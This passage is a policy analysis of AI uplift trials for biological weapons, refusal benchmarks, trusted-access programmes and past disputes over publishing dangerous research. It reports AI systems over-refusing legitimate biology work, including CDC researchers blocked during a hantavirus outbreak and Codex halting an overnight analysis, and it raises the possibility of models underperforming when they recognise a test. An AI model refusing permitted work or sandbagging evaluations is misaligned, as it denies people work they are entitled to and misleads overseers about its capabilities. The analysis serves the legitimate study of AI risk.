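To estimate what an assistant adds, researchers set two groups of volunteers the same task, giving one group the internet and the other the internet plus an AI model. The internet-only group can already download the same sequences and read the same papers, so any gap between the groups comes from the assistant's help and not from publication. Researchers call this gap "uplift". Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues similarly define it as what a model adds to a non-expert's abilities "relative to public tools alone"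 (*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 2026).

These trials come close to measuring marginal risk, but they measure ability, not harm. The volunteers don't want to hurt anyone, and the researchers wouldn't let them try. To get from ability to harm, someone has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and what would stop them. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do this by multiplying the chances of completing each stage of an attack, given that the earlier stages succeeded. Some invented numbers show how it works:

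- Without AI, a beginner has a 20 percent chance of writing a sound plan, a 5 percent chance of getting the materials and a 2 percent chance of succeeding in the laboratory. The overall chance is 1 in 5,000.
- An assistant raises the chance of a sound plan to 80 percent and changes nothing else. The overall chance is now 1 in 1,250.

The assistant has quadrupled the risk, from 2 to 8 successes per 10,000 attempts. Whether those 6 extra successes are a small increase depends on how many people the weapon would kill. If each success killed a million people, the assistant would add 600 expected deaths per attempt.

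Anterola and colleagues work through an example like this for cyberattacks but decline to give a figure for biology. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that nobody can check the estimates against experience.

### Written plans

Attack plans are the easiest thing to test, and the evidence on them is mixed. In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that four widely used AI platforms had produced feasible attack plans in its tests. According to GAO, the information "wasn't new", but the platforms had combined it within hours instead of weeks or months. That fits the argument that combining public sources is itself a form of help. However, GAO's summary doesn't describe a comparison group that attempted the same work with ordinary search, so the time saved is not an experimental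 result.

In the most recent controlled trial, reported in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company had a small number of people plan the production of a dangerous virus. It wanted to see whether an early version of its Beam model would help a beginner more than Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The grading rubric listed 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. Reflection cautions that the results aren't statistically significant, that the study covered only one pathogen, and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The trial therefore can't establish which model is more helpful. Because it had no internet-only group, it also can't show how much either model adds to ordinary search.

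Gupta and colleagues, most of whom work or worked at Amazon, published a much larger trial in July 2026. They recruited 527 people with little relevant training to write plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, roughly 140 of them in the biological part. Some used a conventional search engine, others an unreleased AI model, and others planned without the model and then revised their plans with it the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

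The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological plans caused the least concern. After the developers added safeguards, a repeat test showed no material uplift in any area.

This is reassuring, but the standard was strict enough that a real improvement could have fallen short of it. The trial also shows why a dangerous-looking answer is poor evidence of marginal risk. The experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 19 percent of the AI-assisted biological plans, yet those plans were not materially better than plans written with a search engine.

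Anthropic has found larger effects. In its 2025 trials, participants had up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored much higher than the internet-only group and made far fewer critical mistakes. Gupta and colleagues put the improvement at 2.53-fold, based on groups of 8 to 10 people. Anterola and colleagues give 1.82-fold for the same model and 1.97-fold for its successor, Opus 4.5, just short of a twofold threshold set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

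Anterola and colleagues warn that these figures come from small samples and have no confidence intervals, so the rise and fall may both be noise. They also suggest that a model might recognise such a trial as a test and underperform.

The Amazon and Anthropic results can both be right. Anthropic's participants had more time than the six hours Gupta and colleagues allowed for a first plan, and used a different model. Anthropic also reported average scores without requiring the improvement to pass several tests at once.

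Two trials from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. RAND compared 15 teams using models from summer 2023 and found no significant difference in the quality of their plans. OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students with GPT-4 and found at most a mild improvement, which wasn't significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

### Test questions

AI models do best on tasks that people can complete at a computer. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested eight leading models on practical molecular biology tasks, running them as agents that could run code and use biology software. The agents matched or exceeded the experts' scores. No beginners took part, so the test measured what a model can do alone, and a user might get less from it.

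In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and coding problems from eight test collections, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants could use either the internet alone or the internet plus several leading models. AI help raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The researchers had scores from experts working without AI for four of the collections, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

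This trial's headline result is an odds ratio of 4.16 (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times, although *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the claim that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. This is still the clearest positive result in any of these trials.

AI made no measurable difference on one set of virology problems, where the novices scored 0.53 with it and 0.58 without it. The researchers had given every participant the key published paper, and they suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage because nobody had to search for the source.

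If they are right, much of the uplift elsewhere came from finding the right public material, which is close to Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard. A person who already has an agency's file open might gain less from its assistant than the overall result suggests. But the evidence is weak because the participants' AI models didn't receive the paper, some refused to help, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

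Models working alone often outscored novices who had help from the same models, so users were not getting the most out of the AI. The uplift could grow as people become more skilled or delegate more of the work to agents. Zhang and colleagues also found that about nine in ten participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, so refusals apparently did little to reduce any danger the help created.

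### Laboratory work

The largest laboratory trial found much less. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a type of virus not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with no safety classifiers running.

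Five people without AI (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with four people with AI (5.2 percent). A larger share of AI users succeeded at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

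So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. Its results make a very large effect unlikely for beginners using those models, but they don't show that AI was useless.

Many people had expected the trial to show a larger effect. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, one of the trial's authors noted that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 skilled forecasters and 47 specialists in biosecurity or virology. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast was that 27 percent of AI users would complete the core sequence, compared with 12 percent of the others.

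The participants' experience suggests some reasons for the gap. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because hands-on techniques are easier to learn by watching. The models also often gave wrong genetic sequences and chemicals for one of the tasks, and a beginner may not notice these mistakes.

Even the successful participants were far from carrying out a project of their own. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them.

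Two smaller laboratory studies add little evidence. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) describes a project with OpenAI in which AI guided non-experts through engineering bacteria to produce insulin. The laboratory announced that the findings showed ways AI can improve novices' skills. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports the pilot in full. But the pilot had only five people in each group, and Gupta and colleagues describe its result as a trend in favour of AI that the sample was too small to confirm.

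Anthropic's 2024 pilot had eight participants and found no uplift, partly because everyone, including the internet-only group, did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many people think. But the protocols were fairly basic, and the low completion rates in the larger trial suggest that skill is still a serious barrier to harder work.

### How well the results apply to late-2026 models

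According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), such evidence applies to particular models and quickly goes out of date. Most of these trials used models that are now at least a generation old.

| Trial | Models participants used | Relevance to assistants in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Kimi K3 and an early version of Beam | Recent models, but no comparison with ordinary search |
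| Gupta and colleagues | One unnamed model, before its release | Hard to judge, because readers can't tell how capable it was |
| Anthropic, written plans | Claude models from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 | Older models, and groups too small to establish a trend |
| Zhang and colleagues | Models from the first half of 2025, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Probably understates help with computer-based work |
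| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 models, with GPT-5 added in August | Probably understates help with planning and analysis, less clearly with hands-on work |

Newer models are probably better at choosing the right sequences, which is the work that went wrong in the laboratory trial. It is a digital task, and the agents in *ABC-Bench* reached expert level on tasks of that general kind. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

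Progress on hands-on skill is harder to infer from test scores. A better chatbot still can't do physical laboratory work, although Anterola and colleagues expect automation to reduce this barrier. Late-2026 models probably give beginners considerably more help with analysis than the 2025 trials measured. They probably also give somewhat more help in the laboratory, but nobody has yet established how much more.

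Nearly all these trials also recruited beginners. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with more training, reasoning that they could plan an attack without AI. This makes sense for testing whether AI creates new attackers, but it leaves out the trained people Palacios, the virologist, worried about. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also raises the possibility that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

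A small improvement might matter more for an expert than a large one for a beginner. An expert might have an 80 percent chance of writing a sound plan and a 50 percent chance at each of the other two stages, for an overall chance of 20 percent. If AI raises the first figure only to 90 percent, the overall chance rises to 22.5 percent. That increase of 2.5 percentage points is about 40 times the beginner's in the earlier example. The numbers are again invented, and far fewer people have such training, but a trial of beginners isn't enough to determine how dangerous it is to offer an assistant to everyone.

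### If the user can turn to another model

Hong et al. and Zhang et al. both kept AI-generated answers out of their control groups' searches, which allowed a clean comparison with ordinary search. But if an agency's assistant refused to help someone today, that person wouldn't rely on ordinary search, because they could download the file and give it to another chatbot. Compared with this alternative, the agency's assistant adds danger only if it is more capable or less restricted than the other models the person can use.

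Reflection's trial used such an alternative, Kimi K3. If people can already get better help from Kimi K3, releasing a less helpful model adds little danger.

But every company can make this argument. Each new model may look harmless next to the last one, even if AI as a whole has made attacks much easier. Anterola and colleagues warn that when one company adopts weaker safety thresholds, the others face pressure to match it. OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk, which they quote, avoids the problem of comparing each model with the last by using the tools available in 2021 as the baseline.

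The right comparison depends on the decision. Legislators considering rules for all AI models should compare AI with ordinary search, because they need to know how much danger AI has added in total. An agency deciding whether its own chatbot should refuse a question needs to know how much danger that refusal would prevent. This will often be much less, because the refusal does not affect other models.

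### An assistant limited to one agency's data

No study has yet tested an assistant that answers only from one agency's open data. All the trials used general-purpose models, usually with the internet available, and their tasks went well beyond explaining a published dataset.

An assistant limited in this way might add less danger. It couldn't search for laboratory methods outside the agency's collection, and its system prompt could restrict it to describing the records. But the model would still have whatever biology it learned in training, even if it were instructed to use only the agency's data. The limit would also protect less if a health agency's collection included research papers as well as sequences.

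An agency could test for this added danger without asking anyone to plan an attack. It could divide volunteers into three groups and give them all harmless tasks that need similar skills, such as choosing sequences for a diagnostic test. The first group would have the public files and ordinary search, the second would also have the agency's assistant, and the third would have a general-purpose chatbot instead of the assistant. Comparing the first two groups would show what the assistant adds to public data, and comparing the last two would show whether people could get the same help elsewhere. The trial would need far more than 10 people per group, and some should be trained biologists.

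Until someone runs such a trial, an agency has to judge from the evidence on general-purpose models. Comparing two seasons of influenza sequences is the kind of computer-based work where AI clearly helps beginners, but much more than a comparison is needed to make a usable weapon. When someone asks for a laboratory plan, the evidence supports some caution, especially since AI's effect on experts is almost untested. But it doesn't show how much danger the agency's assistant would remove by refusing.

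## How often refusals stop legitimate work

Refusals also do harm, mostly to people who had an ordinary reason to ask. The most direct test so far suggests that most assistants can't reliably tell dangerous requests from harmless ones in biology. If they could, this harm would be small, and an agency could accept refusals even where it was unsure how much danger they removed.

### BioSecBench-Refusal

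*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) introduced a benchmark in July 2026 with 61 "Routine" tasks, which are legitimate analyses adapted from published papers, and 46 "Red-Team" tasks, which are fictional projects that resemble real research but conceal a biological hazard. A perfect assistant would complete every Routine task and refuse every Red-Team task. Fourteen specialists in fields such as virology, immunology and plant biology wrote the tasks.

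The developers tested 16 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness, the software that lets the model open files and run code. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent on the Routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the Red-Team tasks. According to LatchBio, nearly every configuration refused legitimate work more often than concealed hazards, and Anthropic's Opus models had the highest refusal rates on both. The gap was wider for more dangerous organisms, although the highest biosafety level had too few tasks to draw a conclusion.

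Configurations that refused more hazardous requests also refused more legitimate work. The correlation between the two rates was 0.91, close to the maximum of 1, so strict models seem to have caught more hazards mainly by refusing more of everything. LatchBio concludes, plausibly, that refusals depended on the wording of a request, since legitimate research on viruses is full of words such as "pathogen". But the correlation is less certain than it looks, because there were only 16 configurations and those from the same vendor probably shared a filter.

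Vendor filters caused most of the refusals. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40 percent of the Routine tasks before they reached the model, and the model refused another 4 percent. An agency that rewrote its system prompt to make GPT-5.5 refuse less often could prevent at most about one in eleven of these refusals and would have to take up the rest with OpenAI.

The developers also asked models to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok then correctly rejected between 14.5 and 19.6 percent of the Red-Team tasks, up from 13 percent. LatchBio takes this as preliminary evidence that a model's reasoning can catch threats that would otherwise get through. But in one configuration GPT-5.5's refusal rate on Routine tasks reached 20 percent, so the model may simply have become more likely to reject any task.

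The benchmark's developers, LatchBio and American Wetware, have an interest in the result because both would probably benefit from looser guardrails. LatchBio makes data software for biologists, and American Wetware's Patrick Boyle described the daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration". The developers have published the results and records of the agents' work, so other people can check individual refusals.

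The choice of tasks matters more than the developers' motives. The Routine tasks generally contained many words that filters screen for, while the Red-Team tasks were meant to pass as normal research, so together they are close to the hardest test a filter could face. Filters presumably stop a far larger share of open requests for help with a weapon than of the Red-Team tasks, and block a far smaller share of questions about vaccination rates than of the Routine tasks. The tasks also resemble what a CDC scientist might ask an AI assistant for agency staff more than what a schoolteacher might ask a public one.

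Later results suggest that vendors can improve on these rates. While SecureBio was finishing its evaluation, Google added a filter to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model's refusals on SecureBio's hazardous questions rose by almost 30 percent, but it still answered the permitted questions as often as before. SecureBio calls the trade-off between the two kinds of error "real but bounded".

In later testing by LatchBio, Grok 4.6 was the only model that refused more than half of the Red-Team tasks and answered more than half of the Routine ones. Nearly all of its refusals came from the model, not a filter. This is a clear improvement, but a model that meets both thresholds could still refuse almost half of a biologist's legitimate requests.

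### Legitimate requests refused for each harmful one stopped

Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests that even a fairly accurate filter stops will be harmless. LatchBio reports that GPT-5.5 refused 44 percent of the Routine tasks and 13 percent of the Red-Team tasks. Suppose that 10,000 people ask an assistant for help with biology, and one of them means harm. If those rates applied to harmless and harmful requests, the assistant would refuse about 4,400 of the harmless requests and have a 13 percent chance of refusing the harmful one.

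- Legitimate requests refused: 9,999 × 0.44 = about 4,400
- Harmful requests stopped: 1 × 0.13 = 0.13 on average
- Legitimate requests refused for each harmful one stopped: 4,400 ÷ 0.13 = about 34,000

In general:

*legitimate requests refused per harmful one stopped = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (f ÷ h)*

Here *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *f* is the share of legitimate requests that the assistant refuses, and *h* is the share of harmful requests that it refuses.

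It isn't clear whether the 13 percent includes requests that OpenAI's filter blocked. If it doesn't, GPT-5.5 stops more harmful requests than this calculation assumes. The table's last column therefore shows the best case, in which the assistant stops every harmful request but still refuses 44 percent of legitimate ones.

| Harmful share of requests | Legitimate refusals per harmful request stopped, at 13 percent | The same, if it stops every harmful request |
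|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 340 | About 44 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,400 | About 440 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 34,000 | About 4,400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3.4 million | About 440,000 |

In the middle column, refusing at random would work better. If an assistant randomly refused 44 percent of all requests, it would stop 44 percent of the harmful ones, and the ratio at 1 in 10,000 would be about 10,000 instead of 34,000. The benchmark leaves out the easy cases that filters handle well, so this result doesn't justify replacing filters with random refusals. But it suggests that a refusal of a serious research request is almost no evidence of whether the person asking is dangerous. On the same assumptions, Grok 4.6 would do better than random refusal, because it refused less than half of the Routine tasks and more than half of the others.

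The true share of harmful requests is unknown. Gounder counted five cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, which is very few for a popular chatbot, though the company may have missed others. Attackers are probably more common among people who ask about dangerous viruses than among people who ask about hay fever, but most of the world's virologists ask about dangerous viruses too.

An agency's public assistant would probably have a much lower ratio of harmful to legitimate requests, because many of its users would ask about topics such as case counts and vaccine schedules. If it received one harmful request for every 10,000 legitimate ones, refused 1 percent of the legitimate requests and stopped half of the harmful ones, it would refuse about 200 legitimate requests for each harmful one it stopped. Those percentages are invented, but an agency could measure how often its assistant refuses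 legitimate requests by having staff review a sample of the questions it refused and answered. Measuring the share of harmful requests it stops would be much harder without writing realistic harmful requests.

### When a very high ratio could still be worthwhile

Refusing 34,000 legitimate requests to stop one harmful request may be justified if the harmful one could lead to a catastrophe. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that each refusal of a legitimate request wastes $50 of someone's time, so that 34,000 of them cost $1.7 million. If an engineered pandemic would cost $10 trillion, the refusals are worthwhile as long as stopping one harmful request has more than about a 1 in 6 million chance of preventing that pandemic. At 200 refusals for each harmful request stopped, the chance would need to be only 1 in a billion.

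Anthropic reasoned similarly when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It expected its classifier to flag many harmless requests and frustrate legitimate users, but accepted this because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". Even after its August update, the company deliberately kept a safety margin, so the classifier still flags some requests that are very likely harmless.

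The required chance is low, but it is the chance that three things are all true: the person can carry out an attack, the assistant's help would make the difference, and no other model could provide the same help. Fetching or comparing influenza records almost certainly falls short of that standard, but a laboratory plan might meet it.

The calculation also values every legitimate request at $50, and some are worth far more. The people biology filters block most often include vaccine developers and outbreak investigators. A calculation that counts a tiny chance of causing a pandemic as a reason to refuse must also count the tiny chance that refusing delays the response to one. With both included, the result is much less certain than the simple calculation suggests.

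Even an ordinary refusal can delay work by more than a few minutes when an agent is doing it. A biologist reported on OpenAI's forum that Codex, the company's coding agent, stopped and displayed a warning after being left to work through the night before a deadline (*Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*). If each step of a 20-step analysis had an independent 5 percent chance of refusal, about 64 percent of such analyses would be interrupted at least once. Others on the forum reported smaller problems. A diabetes researcher faced an extra check on every turn of a conversation, and a virologist in Taiwan couldn't get an answer about how acidity changes inside infected cells.

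These posts are good evidence that the problem exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is, because people rarely post on a forum when a chatbot answers their question.

### The hantavirus outbreak of 2026

In the spring or early summer of 2026, Claude's restrictions blocked CDC researchers working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. This is the best-known case at a public science agency, but the article gives it only one sentence and doesn't explain what the researchers asked, which Claude product they were using or whether Anthropic later gave them access.

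The outbreak began on a cruise ship, the MV Hondius, and killed three people (Reuters, 2026). CDC formally ended its response on 24 June.

CDC staff's use of Claude is surprising because HHS had already disabled its employees' access (NOTUS, *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*). The researchers might have had an exemption, worked through an outside partner or used their own accounts.

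It is also unclear which model the researchers used. Fable 5 came out in June, so its strictest period overlapped with the end of the CDC response. If they were using Fable 5, "blocked" might mean that a less capable model answered them. But an older Claude model could also have refused them.

The incident shows that a guardrail can block researchers whom a government employs to study a dangerous virus, at a time when delay does the most harm. It can't show how often guardrails interfere with public health work, or that this one slowed the response. Nothing suggests that anyone thought these researchers were dangerous. The simplest explanation is that the guardrail had no way to identify them.

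### Trusted access programmes

AI companies now try to solve this problem by giving vetted users and organisations trusted access. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims (OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*).

OpenAI's main biology programme is open only to organisations. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to provide a verifiable identity and affiliation, show that they have authority to apply, and have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Approved uses include public health work, genomics and biological data analysis, which would cover much of what CDC and NIH scientists do.

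The organisation also has to confirm on the form that it has ways to report misconduct, basic controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. OpenAI may suspend access without a refund whenever it thinks this is necessary for safety.

OpenAI clearly expects some government customers, because it does not make public bodies promise to cover its legal costs if the law forbids them to do so. It has a separate application process for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable model for biology. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a further programme for vetted developers and government partners working on defences against biological threats. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reported that federal agencies would get early access to the life-sciences model.

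Anthropic offers the same model under two names. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone, while Mythos 5.2 has looser guardrails and is open only to vetted users. Biologists can apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It also covers the company's Opus and Sonnet models, with guardrails that permit more biology.

Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by September 2026. That month, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said that only a set of US organisations could use the Mythos model of the time. Scientists without this access still had their life-science research questions sent to Opus. Anthropic had announced an 85 percent fall in blocked biology questions, but this applied to elementary biology and medical questions, so it did little for professional researchers. In August, Anthropic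 offered discounted plans to heads of academic laboratories whose status it had verified, but still limited those working in biology and chemistry to Opus.

Outside biology, the two versions may differ little. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's guardrails intervened. A space or weather agency might therefore never need to apply for Mythos.

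### Vetting agency staff and vetting the public

Agency staff are unusually easy to vet because their employer has done much of the checking. NIH already logs what its staff ask its internal chatbot, so little would change there if a vendor required oversight.

If only one in a million requests from vetted government scientists is harmful, a guardrail with GPT-5.5's error rates would refuse about 3.4 million legitimate requests for each harmful one it stopped. The main argument for restricting vetted scientists too is that a malicious expert could do much more damage than a malicious beginner. Credentials don't rule out misuse, since CBS News reported that the people Anthropic blocked in September were scientists. So it makes sense for vendors to keep logs and some limits even for approved staff.

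Agencies with unpublished data may dislike those logs. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, for safety monitoring. It is introducing a system that would store the data on the customer's infrastructure and still run automated checks. This system might suit a health agency better.

An agency would need to arrange access before an outbreak, because a vendor may ask for more documents before it approves an application. It would also need a second option, because a virologist who depends on one vendor's programme could lose the tool in the middle of an emergency. According to Anthropic's list of announcements, Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and the company restored it to some US organisations only after the government approved. HHS staff had already lost all access to Claude for political reasons.

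None of this works well for the public. A schoolteacher has no biology research institution to apply through, and OpenAI's programme leaves out even some professional scientists. The virologist in Taiwan couldn't apply because the university had no institutional account. An immunology student in the United States, whose department paid for a personal account, suggested on the same forum that OpenAI vet individuals every year using background checks, transcripts and publications. This would help scientists at small institutions, but not a teacher or a local reporter, who would have no such documents.

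M-25-05 lists compulsory registration among the barriers to open data that agencies should remove, which weighs against making visitors prove who they are before using an agency's assistant. An agency also cannot simply connect its public chatbot to a model obtained through trusted access. OpenAI limits such access to the uses in the approved application and expects the organisation to oversee its users, which an agency cannot do when its chatbot is open to anyone.

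An agency with one assistant for staff and another for the public will probably need looser settings for vetted staff and the vendor's standard settings for the public, with a link to the data whenever the public assistant refuses. The public can still benefit from the staff's access. If people often ask how this season's influenza sequences differ from last season's, a virologist could prepare the comparison with the less restricted model, check it and publish it as a web page. The public assistant would then only need to find and summarise that page, although a filter triggered by the wording might block even this.

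## What past disputes over dangerous research papers show

A trusted access programme gives approved scientists hazardous help that it withholds from everyone else. In December 2011, the US government tried to do much the same with two unpublished papers on bird flu. It never found a workable way to choose and supply the approved readers, and four months later it agreed that the journals should publish both papers.

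Governments and journals have argued several times over whether to publish dangerous research. Those disputes are the best evidence on whether withholding information still works once it is nearly public, and on who has the power to order that it be withheld.

### Two papers on bird flu

The H5N1 influenza virus mostly infects birds and rarely passes between people. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* counted 615 confirmed human cases by February 2013, 364 of them fatal. Nobody knew whether the virus could evolve to spread easily among people.

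NIH funded two groups to find out whether H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led one at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and Ron Fouchier led the other at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Using different methods, the groups separately produced versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as a stand-in for people. Kawaoka sent his paper to *Nature* and Fouchier his to *Science*.

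Fouchier had already announced the result at a conference in September 2011. The press seized on the story of what he called "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. The details were less frightening, since Kawaoka's virus didn't kill the ferrets and Fouchier's spread less easily than seasonal flu.

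Officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. The board is a panel of outside experts that advises the government on research that others could misuse. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal authority to stop publication or require changes.

The board's 22 voting members and about two dozen advisers and non-voting members spent five and a half weeks on the papers, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. They exchanged hundreds of emails and held more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November, the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and data that would let someone repeat the experiments.

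HHS agreed and made the request public on 20 December. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) described the recommendations as non-binding. The board's chair, microbiologist Paul Keim, said "the worst-case scenarios here are just enormous" (Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*). Both journals held the papers without being ordered to.

### The search for approved readers

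The board still wanted some people to see the details. Laboratories that monitor bird flu might have used them to recognise a dangerous strain early, so NIH promised a secure way to share them with people who had a legitimate need. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said the journal's response would depend heavily on a written plan for doing this.

The government didn't produce a working system in time. The NSABB wrote in its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) that such a system raised complex questions, "many of them legal issues".

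Classification was the government's usual tool for restricting research, under National Security Decision Directive 189. But it would have shut out most of the people officials wanted to reach, such as public health scientists in Asia without American security clearances. It also couldn't have taken the data away from Fouchier, who was in Rotterdam.

FOIA and export law both complicated the selective sharing of unclassified papers. If a federal agency held the full text, anyone could request it under FOIA, which has no exemption for dangerous biology. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* explained in 2006 that export controls don't apply to fundamental research unless the government reviews it before publication. Papers that officials had reviewed and cut might therefore have lost the export exemption, and sending the missing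 pages to a foreign laboratory could then have required a licence.

Someone also had to decide who could read the research. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks had been sending virus samples to international laboratories under a 2011 agreement that promised them a share of the benefits. If the US government had chosen the readers, scientists in those countries would have needed its permission to read research that depended on this kind of cooperation. The World Health Organization (WHO) warned in late December that the new research could undermine the agreement.

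In February 2012, WHO brought together 22 experts, including both lead scientists. They favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody could set up a system for selective sharing quickly enough. Fouchier said he was "pleasantly surprised" by how much the participants agreed (Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*).

In January, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments to make H5N1 more transmissible among mammals. They later extended the pause, which lasted about a year.

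### The board's reversal

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. It considered revised manuscripts, unpublished data on how the virus was evolving and a classified security briefing, and this time it questioned the authors. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

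The majority thought neither paper would enable anyone to cause harm in the near term, because the changes described did not appear to make a virus both highly lethal and airborne. They also thought the findings could improve surveillance and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. But they wanted *Science* to leave out any additional information that would let someone make a virus with both properties.

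The six dissenters, by contrast, thought the modified virus in Fouchier's data appeared to be as harmful as the original, so the paper would directly help someone misuse it. They also doubted the paper's benefits, because they thought existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread and that the mutations found in a laboratory might differ from those that arise in nature.

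Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained that the board had "kicked the can down the road" on the policy questions, according to *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* from CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota. He had a point, because both sides agreed that the government urgently needed a way to share sensitive findings selectively, and it still didn't have one.

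NIH's director and the health secretary accepted the recommendations in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. *Science* had to wait for Dutch regulators (HealthDay's *U.S. gives green light to publish* (2012)). They regarded sending the manuscript abroad as an export that needed a licence. Fouchier first planned to ignore them, but then applied for the licence and got it, and *Science* published his paper in June. Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court and lost in 2013. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling the main question.

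The request therefore delayed publication by roughly half a year. No known attack has used either paper, but biological attacks are so rare that this is only weak evidence that publication was safe. The benefits are also hard to measure. CDC did publish an inventory of worrying genetic changes for laboratories to look for in new H5N1 samples, which is the kind of use the majority had in mind.

### Four other disputes

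In 1979, the government sued *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, to stop it from printing an article by Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had no security clearance and said he had worked from public sources and interviews. But US law treats information about nuclear weapons as "born classified", even when someone develops it without government help. A federal judge blocked the article in March. He thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, though he accepted that it wasn't a do-it-yourself guide.

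The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court had ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* printed the article about six months after the court order.

In 2005, government scientists and their colleagues prepared papers giving the last parts of the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people, and describing how they had reconstructed the virus. Shortly before publication, health officials asked the NSABB to review the papers. The board voted unanimously in favour of publication, and the authors added a statement about safety and the value of the work. Donald Kennedy, then editor of *Science*, later wrote that he would have published even if the board had voted against it, unless the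 government had classified the paper.

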